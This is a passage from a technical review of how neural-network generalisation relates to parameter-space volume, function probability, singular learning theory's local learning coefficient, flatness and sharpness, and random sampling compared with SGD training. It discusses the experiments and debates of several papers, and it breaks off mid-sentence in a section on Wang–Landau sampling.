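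The main difficulty comes from raising r to the power n. In a network with a million parameters, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^4321 times as much. The true average therefore depends on rare directions in which r is very long, and a sample of 100 or 1,000 directions will almost certainly miss them.

Suppose a region is a 1,000-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the others. A random direction mixes all the axes, and the short ones largely determine the distance to the boundary, so nearly every measured distance is about 1.4. A sphere with the same volume would have a radius of about 3.2. The typical estimate is therefore too small by a factor of roughly 10^352, although averaging over enough directions would give the right volume.

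Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error with importance sampling. They sample flat directions more often, then divide each result by a factor that corrects for the uneven sampling. To find the flat directions in large networks, they use the running averages of squared gradients that Adam, a common training algorithm, already stores for each parameter. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid and the directions were chosen ideally, every sample would give the exact volume.

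The corrected estimate can still be far too low, but it is very unlikely to be far too high. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10^100 is at most 1 in 10^100. So when two versions of the method give different estimates, the larger is almost certainly better. By this test, using the diagonal of the Hessian worked much better than choosing directions evenly. A version based on the full Hessian hardly helped, which surprised the researchers.

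They applied the method to three networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs used to compare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Small network for handwritten digits | 4,810 | 773 images |
| ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 | 3.4 million | 1,024 images |
| Pythia 31M, a language model | 31 million | 20 texts, 10,926 tokens in total |

For Pythia, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 decimal digits per parameter. This estimate depends heavily on the cutoff, because the volume in these experiments grew roughly as the cutoff to the power n/2. Raising the cutoff tenfold would remove about 15 million of the 360 million zeros. The comparison covers only 20 texts, so some networks in the region may behave differently on other texts.

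The researchers also trained a "poisoned" image classifier, which fits the training data but also learns to do badly on a separate set of images. At the end of training, its estimated volume was smaller than a normal classifier's. The difference appeared even when they compared behaviour only on ordinary training images, where the two classifiers performed equally well. For much of training, however, the poisoned classifier had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal classifier's only at around 30,000 steps, when its errors on new images also began to diverge.

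This result would support the method more strongly if we knew how far the estimates fall below the true volumes. Both estimates are lower bounds, so part of the difference between them could come from one region being harder to measure. The ranking was the same with and without importance sampling, which makes this less likely. Scherlis and Belrose say it is unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, and suggest checking them with a slower method that combines samples from a series of random walks.

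A local volume also differs from P(f) because one function can occupy many regions. Reordering the 40 units in a hidden layer gives about 8 × 10^47 settings that compute the same function, usually in separate places. For a layer of 1,000 units, the number is about 10^2568. Even that is small compared with a factor of 10^360,000,000, so reordering alone would barely change the logarithm. But the weights may compute the function in a different way in other regions, which the method cannot detect. The method can also underestimate the volume of the anchor's own region if that region curves, because straight lines from the anchor leave it. However, the region includes functions that differ slightly from the anchor's, so the estimate is not strictly a lower bound on P(f).

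### The learning coefficient: how fast the volume shrinks

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies how the volume changes with the cutoff, rather than the volume at one cutoff. Lau, Furman and colleagues adapted the theory's main quantity to single trained networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). Near a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

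For the loss w² + v², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ is 1. For the loss w² alone, they form a strip of width 2√ε that extends along the v direction, so λ is 1/2.

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Volume left when ε falls to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| w² + v² | 1 | 1/100 |
| w² | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| w²v⁴ | 1/4 | about 1/3 |

When the loss curves upward in every direction, as in the first row, λ is half the number of parameters. Directions that leave the loss unchanged, or raise it more slowly than quadratically, make λ smaller. One can also read λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the parameters when an already small excess loss is halved.

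The rescaling that changes curvature does not affect the exponent λ. In the one-unit network, the settings with almost no loss form a narrow strip around the curve vw = 1. The strip is narrower where the curvature is higher, but its width shrinks as √ε everywhere, so λ is 1/2 at every point on the curve.

The same reasoning applies to any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse. Near any given setting, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, so it does not alter the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove this invariance in general. Weighting the volume by a smooth probability density that is positive near the minimum likewise leaves the exponent unchanged. So λ, unlike P(f), is the same whether one draws the old or the new parameters uniformly.

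However, λ can change if the inverse is not smooth. Suppose the loss is t², and we replace the parameter t with its cube root, u. The loss is then u⁶, and λ falls from 1/2 to 1/6, although the model can still compute the same functions.

λ gains this invariance by discarding the volume's actual size, so λ alone cannot determine which of two regions is larger at a given cutoff. The losses w² and 10,000w² both have λ = 1/2, but at any cutoff the second leaves a strip of weights only a hundredth as wide.

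Two weight settings that compute the same function can also have different values of λ. Suppose all inputs to the one-unit network are positive and the correct output is always 0. The setting w = 1, v = 0 gives this output and has λ = 1/2. The setting w = −1, v = 1 also gives it, but the hidden unit is switched off, so small changes to either weight have no effect. The volume near that setting therefore does not shrink, and λ is 0.

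### Estimating the coefficient

Researchers know exact values of λ, or upper limits on it, only for certain kinds of network, as *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) describes. For the rest, Lau and colleagues estimate it with a random walk that starts at the trained parameters. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a small batch of data, some random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is

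λ̂ = (n / ln n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where n is the number of training examples.

The formula works because the walk visits settings with excess loss L in proportion to exp(−tL), where t = n/ln n. If the volume of settings with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/t, and multiplying by t gives λ. With 50,000 examples, t is about 4,621, so if the average loss during the walk is 0.02 above the starting loss, the estimate of λ is about 92.

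Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which have many layers but can compute only linear functions. The estimates closely matched theoretical values for models with up to 100 million parameters. For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, nobody knows the true values, so the researchers only compared estimates from similar training runs. Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimates and better accuracy on new images.

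*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) points out that the walk is not guaranteed to explore the region properly and that calibrating its settings can take substantial resources. One of those settings is the strength of the pull towards the start, which *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses so that the walk covers the whole minimum without reaching nearby minima.

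The pull also weakens the invariance, because it uses ordinary distance between parameters. If the strength of the pull equals t and we treat the loss as quadratic, the estimate for the one-unit network is about 0.33 at w = v = 1 and 0.50 at w = 10, v = 0.1, although λ is 1/2 at both. With a pull a hundred times weaker, both estimates are within 1% of 1/2. Lau and colleagues report that their estimates passed a test of invariance under rescaling in one experiment, but passing depends on a suitable choice of pull.

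The estimates also differ from Scherlis and Belrose's results. Their volumes shrank with an exponent of about n/2, where n is the number of parameters. This is the largest value λ can have, and published values of λ for networks are lower. They suggest that the difference comes from measuring changes in behaviour instead of loss, or from weighting the volume by the initialisation distribution. No one has yet tested either explanation directly.

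### Skalse's criticism

In singular learning theory, a Bayesian learner weights each parameter setting by a prior distribution and by how well the setting fits the data. A central theorem is that, with n examples, the total weight of a region around a minimum falls roughly as n^(−λ), apart from the effect of the loss. If two regions fit equally well and have λ = 10 and λ = 12, then with 10,000 examples this factor makes the first region's weight 10^8 times larger. With enough data, regions with low λ therefore dominate. Some explanations of the theory go further and suggest that low λ means a simple function, and that this is why neural networks generalise.

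Joar Skalse objects to that last step in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse, who had worked with Mingard, Valle Pérez and Louis on whether gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner, accepts the mathematics and the comparison with Bayesian learning, but argues that nothing in the theorem connects low λ with simple functions. Skalse describes a learner that fits polynomials using redundant parameters, which are meant to give a more complicated polynomial the lower λ.

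The same point holds in a smaller example, a model that computes a straight line. Suppose its loss is the average squared error and its inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. One version of the model stores the intercept and the cube root of the slope, while another stores the slope and the cube root of the intercept. Both can express every straight line.

| True function | λ if the model stores the cube root of the slope | λ if the model stores the cube root of the intercept |
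|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| f(x) = x | 1 | 2/3 |

If the true function is the constant 1, the correct slope is zero. If the model stores the slope's cube root, b, the loss rises only as b⁶, which contributes 1/6 to λ instead of 1/2. In the other version, the line f(x) = x has the lower λ. So which of the two functions has the lower λ depends on how the model stores them.

Skalse argues that a learner's preferences among functions come from its prior and its parameter–function map, and that the theory "abstracts away from both". On this view, λ cannot explain generalisation because it is independent of the prior, which is also what makes it robust. Skalse also objects that the theorem describes what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Classical learning theory already explains why most learners do well in that case, and the puzzle is why networks do well with limited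 data.

Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, replied that λ measures how much more precisely one must specify nearly correct parameters to improve them further, which depends on the model. It was never meant to measure the length of the shortest program for a function. He added that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with far more parameters than examples can generalise at all, but does not explain why neural networks in particular do so on real data. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism, and Murfet accepted that some introductions to the theory had misled readers about it.

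Murfet and Skalse still disagree about how much the theory contributes. According to Murfet, it reduces the second question to why networks trained on natural data have a low λ, a low loss and a low singular fluctuation. Skalse thinks studying the parameter–function map directly is more promising. On the amount of data, Murfet replied that the formulas have worked well for small models with fairly little data, but that their usefulness for large language models is an open question.

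Other replies defended a link between λ and simplicity in real networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a function whose graph is made of straight segments. If two neighbouring segments line up, the joint between them can move along the line without changing the function, so a function with fewer bends has more freedom in its parameters. In the polynomial example, much of the redundancy is instead the same for every function. Skalse agreed that low λ probably does go with simplicity in neural networks, but pointed out that this is a fact about neural networks and does not follow from the general theorem.

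*Simple versus Short* shows that λ can differ from program length even when the parameters weren't designed to make them differ. It considers a computer that sometimes misreads the symbols of its own program. If misreading a symbol once never changes the output, the loss rises with a higher power of the error probability, and the symbol adds less to λ. Of two programs with the same length and accuracy, the one that corrects its own errors can therefore have the lower λ. It is unknown whether training neural networks also favours such error correction.

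## Do these measures predict which trained networks generalise?

Networks that fit the same training data can still differ in accuracy on new inputs. To test whether a measure predicts this difference, researchers train a set of networks, calculate the measure for each one, and compare it with the network's accuracy on data not used in training. They usually summarise the comparison with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the measure and accuracy rank the networks in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

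The size of this correlation depends on what makes the networks differ. Large differences in accuracy, such as those caused by training some networks on deliberately wrong labels, are easier to predict than the small differences between ordinary training runs.

### Bennett's comparison of 100 networks

*Are Flat Minima an Illusion?* compares weakness, sharpness and simplicity across 100 networks with the same architecture and training. On MNIST, the correlation with generalisation was +0.374 for weakness (p = 0.00012) and −0.226 for sharpness. Simplicity had no detectable relationship with generalisation (p = 0.848). On Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing, the correlation for weakness was +0.384, and simplicity was somewhat predictive. Bennett concludes that weakness is "the actual driver" of good generalisation.

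On MNIST, weakness accounts for about 14% of the variation in the networks' accuracy ranking and sharpness for about 5%, as given by the squares of their rank correlations with accuracy. If the measures and accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the weaker of two randomly chosen networks is more accurate about 63% of the time, and the less sharp of the two is more accurate about 58% of the time.

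With 100 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the strength of the correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.53 for weakness and from about 0.03 to 0.40 for sharpness. These intervals overlap a lot, so the evidence that weakness is the better predictor is modest. Networks with identical architecture and training also usually have similar accuracies, so chance differences on the test images can make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

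The negative correlation for sharpness (−0.226) may support flat-minima theory. Bennett treats the +0.374 correlation for weakness as a success, so a higher generalisation score must mean better generalisation. If a higher sharpness score means a steeper minimum, networks at flatter minima generalised better, as the theory predicts. The result would contradict the theory only if higher sharpness scores meant flatter minima.

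These figures come from the paper's abstract, which does not explain how Bennett estimated weakness for an image classifier. The method matters because, as explained earlier, ordinary classifiers have the same weakness unless completions include more than labels. If the estimate used the networks' output probabilities, for example, the correlation might reflect how confident the networks were.

### An advantage that shrinks with more data

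Bennett's second argument concerns batch size, the number of examples used in each training step. On MNIST, the "large-batch generalisation advantage" fell from 1.6% with 2,000 training examples to 0.02% with 60,000. Bennett argues that a quantity whose predictive power depends on the amount of data "is not a cause but a confounder", meaning it only accompanies the real cause.

A ceiling on accuracy could produce much of this fall. Networks trained on all 60,000 digits get nearly every test image right, so one can't beat another by much. If the error fell from 8% to 2% as the training set grew, for example, an advantage that stayed proportional to the error would shrink from 1.6 to 0.4 percentage points. That is still more than 0.02 points, but 0.02 points is only two of the 10,000 test images, and chance can easily produce or hide a difference of a few images.

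The effect of a real cause can also depend on the amount of data. In the three-digit example, only the conjunctions "x1" and "x1 and x2" fit the training data, so the learner's predictions depended on how it chose between them. Once the example 100→1 is added, only "x1" fits, and every way of choosing gives the same result. In Bennett's own arithmetic experiment, the weakest hypothesis beat the shortest by 1 percentage point with 6 examples of addition and by 44 points with 14, so weakness would also be a confounder by Bennett's criterion.

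The direction of the batch-size effect is also unexpected. In 2016, Nitish Keskar and colleagues found that large batches led to sharper minima and worse test error than small batches, which revived interest in flatness. If large batches did better in Bennett's experiment, that is the opposite of the effect flat-minima theory was supposed to explain.

Each new training example can only remove parameter settings from the region that fits the data, so P(S) never rises as the training set grows, whereas accuracy usually does. A larger region can therefore go with better accuracy among networks trained on the same number of examples, but with worse accuracy when that number varies. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that earlier tests compared ordinary minima with those from wrong labels, but not with those from larger sets of correct labels. It also notes that a minimum twice as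 flat along each of N parameters has 2^N times the volume. Training may therefore find flat minima more often because they are larger.

### Function probability and flatness in 2021

Zhang and colleagues compared how well sharpness and P(f) predict test accuracy. To get networks that all fitted the same training set but had very different test accuracies, they trained each network on that set plus an "attack set" of images with wrong labels. The larger the attack set, the worse the network did on test images.

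One task was to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 500 training images and 1,000 test images. The other was to tell cars from cats in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images and 2,000 test images. The researchers used a small network with two hidden layers of 40 units on both tasks, and also used ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They measured sharpness when the training error first reached zero, as the largest rise in loss within a small box around the parameters.

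In all three cases, test accuracy rose closely with log P(f), while its relationship with flatness was much more scattered. The researchers then replaced the standard training algorithm with Adam or with Entropy-SGD, which explicitly seeks flat regions. For the small network, this broke the relationship between flatness and accuracy but left the one with log P(f) almost unchanged. For ResNet-50, switching to Adam weakened the flatness relationship less.

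The researchers estimated P(f) with a Gaussian process, from the labels each network gave the training and test images. They did not use the correct test labels in this calculation, so the result is not circular. However, the attack sets make a strong correlation likely whenever the Gaussian process itself predicts the test labels well.

For example, suppose a random function that fits the training data labels each of 1,000 test images correctly with probability 0.9, independently. A network with k test errors then has

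P(f)/P(S) = 0.9^(1000−k) × 0.1^k.

Each additional error divides P(f) by nine, so log P(f) falls linearly with the number of errors. If the probability were 0.5 instead of 0.9, every network would have the same P(f).

The experiment therefore provides evidence that the prior favours correct labels. It provides less evidence about networks with almost equal accuracy. Some test images are harder than others, so a network that makes ten surprising errors can have a lower P(f) than one that makes twelve unsurprising ones. The strong relationship in this study is not comparable with Bennett's 0.374, because Zhang and colleagues created a wide range of accuracies, while Bennett's networks all had the same architecture and training.

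Zhang and colleagues also examined the network with seven binary inputs, where they could estimate P(f) directly from 10^8 random parameter settings. Among the 1,000 functions that training found most often, those with higher P(f) tended to have flatter minima. The researchers therefore describe flatness as an imperfect local measure of the volume that P(f) captures. The most probable and flattest function was the constant one, so high P(f) counts in a function's favour only if the function fits the data.

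### Small training changes and large changes in the measure

To test whether measures stay stable when accuracy does, Zhang and Louis changed one training choice at a time for ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST. Switching from one training algorithm to another changed the path norm by a factor of about a million. With Adam, reducing the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the norm back to 100,000 or more at the smallest training sets, and it then fell by a factor of about 10,000 as the training set grew. These changes barely affected the test error.

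The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training examples. With standard gradient descent it slowly declined from about 500, while with Adam it rose from about 0.01 to 1. In another test, on 10,000 images in two classes, Zhang and Louis corrupted an increasing share of the labels. As the share grew, the path norm rose at one learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten.

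They prove that this kind of instability can occur even when the predictions are identical. Some networks give the same output when all their weights double. Two training runs of such a network can make the same predictions at every step while their weights differ in size by orders of magnitude. One run uses a fixed learning rate and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The other uses an exponentially increasing learning rate and a different decay schedule.

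The bound based on P(S) did better in these tests. It rose smoothly with the share of corrupted labels and correctly ranked the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty.

But part of the bound's stability is automatic, because P(S) does not depend on which network training produces. It would have the same value for all 100 of Bennett's networks, so it could not rank them. P(S) can help predict which datasets will be difficult for an architecture, but choosing between networks with the same architecture and training data requires a quantity that differs between functions, such as P(f).

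### Flatness when memorisation comes first

Sometimes a network fits all its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, then suddenly generalises after much more training. This is called grokking, and it lets researchers check whether a measure changes when the network memorises or when it generalises.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division. They trained it on half the possible sums for a million steps and tracked its relative flatness, a measure that is lower for flatter minima. Averaged over three runs, relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised the training examples and dropped sharply as it began to generalise. The network's internal representations began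 to form tight clusters by class during memorisation, so clustering was a poorer sign of when generalisation would start.

Han and colleagues then intervened on both properties. Preventing clustering did not change how well networks generalised, but penalising flat solutions delayed generalisation, even in image classifiers and language models that don't normally show grokking. They conclude that relative flatness is "potentially necessary" for generalisation. A delay is weaker evidence for this than a failure to generalise, though, because some of the penalised networks may have generalised without becoming flat.

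The way they calculated relative flatness also complicates the result. They used an upper bound for the last layer that multiplies the squared size of its weights by a term that shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the last-layer weights of a two-class network grow by a factor of about 3.1, raising its confidence from 90% to 99.9%, the bound falls to about a ninth of its earlier value, although the network still assigns the same labels.

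As described earlier, the value of this kind of formula can change even when the output probabilities do not. Opazo leaves open how often these changes are large in ordinary training, but argues that even if large changes were rare, the formula would not be a sound basis for an intervention.

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tried the opposite intervention, making networks flatter with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM trains a network to keep its loss low even after the worst small change to its parameters within a chosen radius. Harwani trained transformers with one or two layers to add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs as training examples. A run counted as generalising if its accuracy passed 99% on both the training pairs and the remaining pairs.

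None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, although they reached by far the flattest minima. Of the 200 runs with weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalised, despite ending at considerably sharper minima. Harwani mainly measured sharpness by the top curvature, but SAM alone also gave the flattest networks on two other measures, including the one Han and colleagues used.

These runs are strong evidence that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation. They are weaker evidence that it is not necessary, because a network can be sharper than those trained with SAM and still be flatter than it was while memorising. Under the theory behind relative flatness, a flat network can also generalise badly if the training examples do not represent the data well. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, an approximate measure of this representativeness improved only when generalisation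 began.

Harwani also constructs two networks that fit the same examples. An input is a list of d values, each either 1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two. The memorising network has one hidden unit per training example and outputs 0 on every input outside the training set. The generalising network has one hidden unit for each of the four combinations of the first two values. Harwani's formulas give the following results for d = 10 and 100 training examples, with the scale of the weights set to 1.

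| Network | Hidden units | Trace of the Hessian | Sum of squared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 100 | 12 | 9,200 |
| Generalising | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The trace does not favour either network, while weight decay strongly favours the generalising one. Choosing the network with the lower top curvature would favour the memorising one, whose top curvature is 0.12. The generalising network's is at least 1, because at least one of its four units handles a quarter or more of the examples.

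When Harwani combined SAM with weight decay, networks generalised in as little as a quarter of the training passes that weight decay alone required. Each SAM step requires an additional pass through the network and back, so the saving in computation is smaller. Harwani argues that once weight decay has shrunk the weights, SAM can no longer settle at a memorising solution where ordinary gradient descent could. This does not fully explain the speed-up. In the example above, the generalising network has the higher top curvature, so by the same criterion SAM could not settle there either.

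Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks in an earlier theoretical paper, *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They proved that flatness implies good generalisation in some settings, but found others in which some of the flattest networks do not generalise.

### Sharper networks that do better

*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* compares common ways of improving a network's accuracy on new images. For each of ten random seeds, the researchers gave every version of ResNet18 the same initial weights and data order. With augmentation, training also used rotated and cropped versions of the images. The table gives average results on CIFAR-10, with training accuracy calculated from the test accuracy and the reported gap between the two.

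| Training method | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Relative flatness (higher is sharper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100.0% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100.0% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 100.0% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 100.0% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 4,971 |

The six methods rank in the same order by sharpness and by accuracy, so the rank correlation is +1, the opposite of what flat-minima theory predicts. Only the difference in accuracy between the first two methods is too small to matter.

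Part of the pattern may come from how completely the networks fitted their training data. In a two-class classifier with the usual loss, the curvature from each example is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to one class. This factor is about 0.01 when the network is 99% confident and 0.001 at 99.9%. A network that has fitted every example with high confidence will therefore look flat, even if it has memorised them. Augmentation makes the training data harder to fit, and the two networks that used it still made some training errors. Weight decay can also limit confidence by keeping the weights small, which may help explain why Harwani's generalising networks were sharper.

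But incomplete fitting cannot fully explain the ranking. SAM raised test accuracy from 72.0% to 79.4% and doubled the measured sharpness, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers trained 100 networks to tell points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, then moved the circles closer together. All the networks still classified every test point correctly, but their minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. When the researchers randomised some labels instead, the networks memorised them and reached far sharper minima. Sharpness can therefore accompany memorisation, but it can also come from a task that requires a precise boundary.

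The large experiments also include results that favour flatness. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, SAM without augmentation raised test accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly reducing sharpness. Of 240 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those trained without any of the additional methods had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy when they were flatter. Those trained with both augmentation and SAM showed no such relationship. A correlation can therefore hold among similar networks and reverse when a study combines networks trained with different methods.

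### Choosing a network

A measure can correlate with generalisation and still be a poor way to choose a network. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, examined this using predictions about molecules, proteins and responses to drugs. For each task they trained pools of 48 networks with different sizes and training settings, then used different measures to pick one. They tested the chosen networks on data that differed from the training data, such as molecules with new structures.

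The usual method is to pick the network with the lowest loss on validation data, which are examples set aside from the same source as the training data. This worked fairly well on the molecular tasks, where the rank correlation between a network's validation loss and its loss on the new data was between 0.44 and 0.77. On the two protein tasks the correlation was close to zero (0.01 and −0.10), so another measure could have been valuable there.

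The researchers' main candidate was the average squared output of a network's hidden units, which they derived from a bound on curvature. On the molecular tasks, its correlation with the generalisation gap (the loss on new data minus the training loss) was about 0.16 to 0.35 after they controlled for architecture and learning rate. These values are somewhat below Bennett's correlation for weakness. Choosing networks by this measure did not consistently give better results than choosing them by validation, and the measure was no more useful where validation failed.

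The loss on new data is the training loss plus the gap between the two, so the network with the smallest gap is not always the best choice. A network with a training loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.05 has a loss of 0.35 on new data. Another with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.20 has a loss of 0.30, so it is the better choice despite its larger gap. When all the networks fit the training data equally well, as members of a version space do, the one with the smallest gap also has the lowest loss on new data.

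On one protein task, about the core of a protein, choosing networks at random gave an average rank correlation of 0.312 between predictions and measurements. Choosing by validation gave 0.320, by the new measure 0.303, and by top curvature 0.229. A simple rule based on the number of parameters did better than validation. Among networks with the same architecture, sharper ones did better on the new data.

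On the other protein task, on the enzyme amylase, the new measure appeared to win in all 20 repetitions. But in a typical chosen network, 99.8% of the hidden units had stopped responding, so the network gave almost the same prediction for every protein. Its error was low only because the average of the training data was hard to beat on the new proteins. A hypothesis that permits every output has a similar advantage on Bennett's test of survival.

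Nagarsekar and colleagues did not test weakness or P(f), but Bennett's correlation gives a rough idea of how well weakness could work for choosing between trained networks. If weakness and accuracy are normally distributed, the network with the greatest weakness out of 100 would on average be about one standard deviation more accurate than the mean, and the most accurate would be about 2.5 standard deviations above it. If the standard deviation of accuracy were 0.1 percentage points, choosing by weakness would raise accuracy by about 0.1 points.

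## Random sampling compared with gradient training

To separate the effect of the training algorithm from that of the architecture, researchers need to compare trained networks with networks that fit the same examples without gradient training. The simplest way to get one is guess and check, in which researchers draw all the parameters at random and redraw them all until the network gets every training example right.

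Guess and check gives no preference among parameter settings that fit the data, so it returns each consistent function f with probability P(f)/P(S). Its average accuracy on new inputs is the accuracy that P(f) alone would produce. If gradient training does much better with the same architecture and examples, the training must cause the difference.

### The volume hypothesis and its rival

Pakman and colleagues state the volume hypothesis as the claim that, among the settings with zero training error, those with low error on new inputs take up a large volume. To test it, they find the test accuracy that has the most volume and compare it with the accuracy that gradient training reaches.

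The rival explanation is implicit bias, which means that the training algorithm tends to reach some solutions that fit the data rather than others. For example, Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent converges to the classifier with the largest margin, the one whose boundary is furthest from the nearest example.

The perceptron without a bias term, used earlier, shows how the two explanations differ. Four of its functions fit the three training examples, and a random draw that fits them computes "x1" 32% of the time. The weights with the largest margin, which are in the proportion 4, −1, −1, compute "x1", so gradient descent on the logistic loss always ends at "x1" if it runs for long enough.

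| True function | Random draws: average accuracy on the five unseen inputs | Gradient descent: accuracy on the same inputs |
|---|---|---|
| "x1" | 83% | 100% |
| "at least two of: x1, x2, not x3" | 67% | 60% |

Implicit bias helps with one target here and hurts with the other. Whether it helps on real data is a question for experiments.

### Guess and check on a few images

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis and tested it with guess and check. They used LeNet, a small image-recognition network with over 10,000 parameters, to tell apart two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. The training sets had between 2 and 32 images, and they drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Although LeNet can fit so few images and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, the random networks that fit them had test accuracy comparable to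 that of networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

In slides about the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, the researchers say they compared only networks with similar training loss, after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. Without this matching, SGD "would perform much much better", because most of the random networks had higher losses. But the volume hypothesis concerns typical weight settings among all those that fit the data, not only among those with unusually low loss.

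For larger training sets, the researchers used other searches without gradients, including pattern search, which changes one parameter at a time. These also generalised about as well as SGD, but according to the slides, this does not directly support the volume hypothesis. A search that improves on its best setting so far does not sample uniformly from the settings that fit the data.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) disputes the emphasis on the loss landscape. The result holds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. On this reading, guess and check works because an ordinary network with random weights nearly always computes a simple function.

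### A better starting point for SGD

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the 2023 experiments had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all of which correctly classified the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, which adjusts the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did not improve.

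The scale of the weights affects only SGD. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten makes the outputs of such a network ten times larger but leaves every label unchanged, so guess and check accepts the same networks as before. SGD, however, depends on the slope of the loss. For each example, the slope with respect to the outputs is 27% of its maximum when the correct class leads by a score of 1, but only about 0.005% when it leads by 10. Large starting weights gave such large scores that training nearly stopped once the network fitted the images, leaving the decision boundary close to some of them.

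Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted all 16 training images, and test accuracy still rose in almost every case. They conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

They then varied the size of the network, using LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet.

| Change | Accuracy of random networks | Accuracy of SGD | P(S) |
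|---|---|---|---|
| More units per layer | about the same | rises | about the same |
| More layers | falls | falls or stays the same | falls |

Extra layers harmed random networks too, so Peleg and Hein attribute that effect to the architecture. Extra width helped only when networks were trained with SGD. P(S) hardly changed with width, so it can't explain why the wider networks were more accurate.

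These experiments used at most 32 training images from two classes, because the compute needed for guess and check grows exponentially with the number of examples. Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth harms networks trained on plenty of data.

### Density of states

Physicists study events that are too rare to find by random sampling by estimating a system's density of states, which is the number of arrangements it has at each energy. For a neural network, the arrangements are parameter settings, and the training loss or accuracy takes the place of energy. The entropy is the logarithm of the volume of parameter settings at a given loss or accuracy.

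*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied this idea to a small network that learned to classify points on a spiral. Among settings with zero training error, those with the most volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy increased with depth. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) studied larger networks with two-valued weights but measured only training loss, so its results do not show how well the networks generalise.

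*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provided the strongest support for the volume hypothesis, using methods from molecular simulation on four learning tasks. According to Pakman and colleagues, the most common test performance among networks with low training loss was in many cases similar to or better than that of networks trained with highly optimised SGD. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the networks were wide enough. The version published in April 2026 also describes the advantage as more pronounced in narrower networks.

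Typical and trained networks can also differ when both generalise. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic and were then made to memorise new, noisy data. The high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, dropped to about 75%.

### How Wang–Landau sampling works

Pakman and colleagues measured networks trained on 30, 300 and 600 images to see whether the amount of training data explained the conflict between Peleg and Hein's results and those of Yang and colleagues.

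Each weight in the networks is either −1 or 1, so volume is measured by counting weight settings. g(A, Q) is the number of settings that classify A training images correctly and have test accuracy Q. The smallest network has 75,958 weights, so its counts add up to 2^75,958, a number with almost 23,000 digits.

An ordinary random walk through these settings would almost never reach one that fits the data. Wang–Landau sampling, which Fugao Wang and David Landau introduced in 2001, corrects for this by steering the walk away from common combinations. At each step the algorithm flips a few weights, between three and nine in these experiments, and works out the new A and Q. It accepts the move with probability

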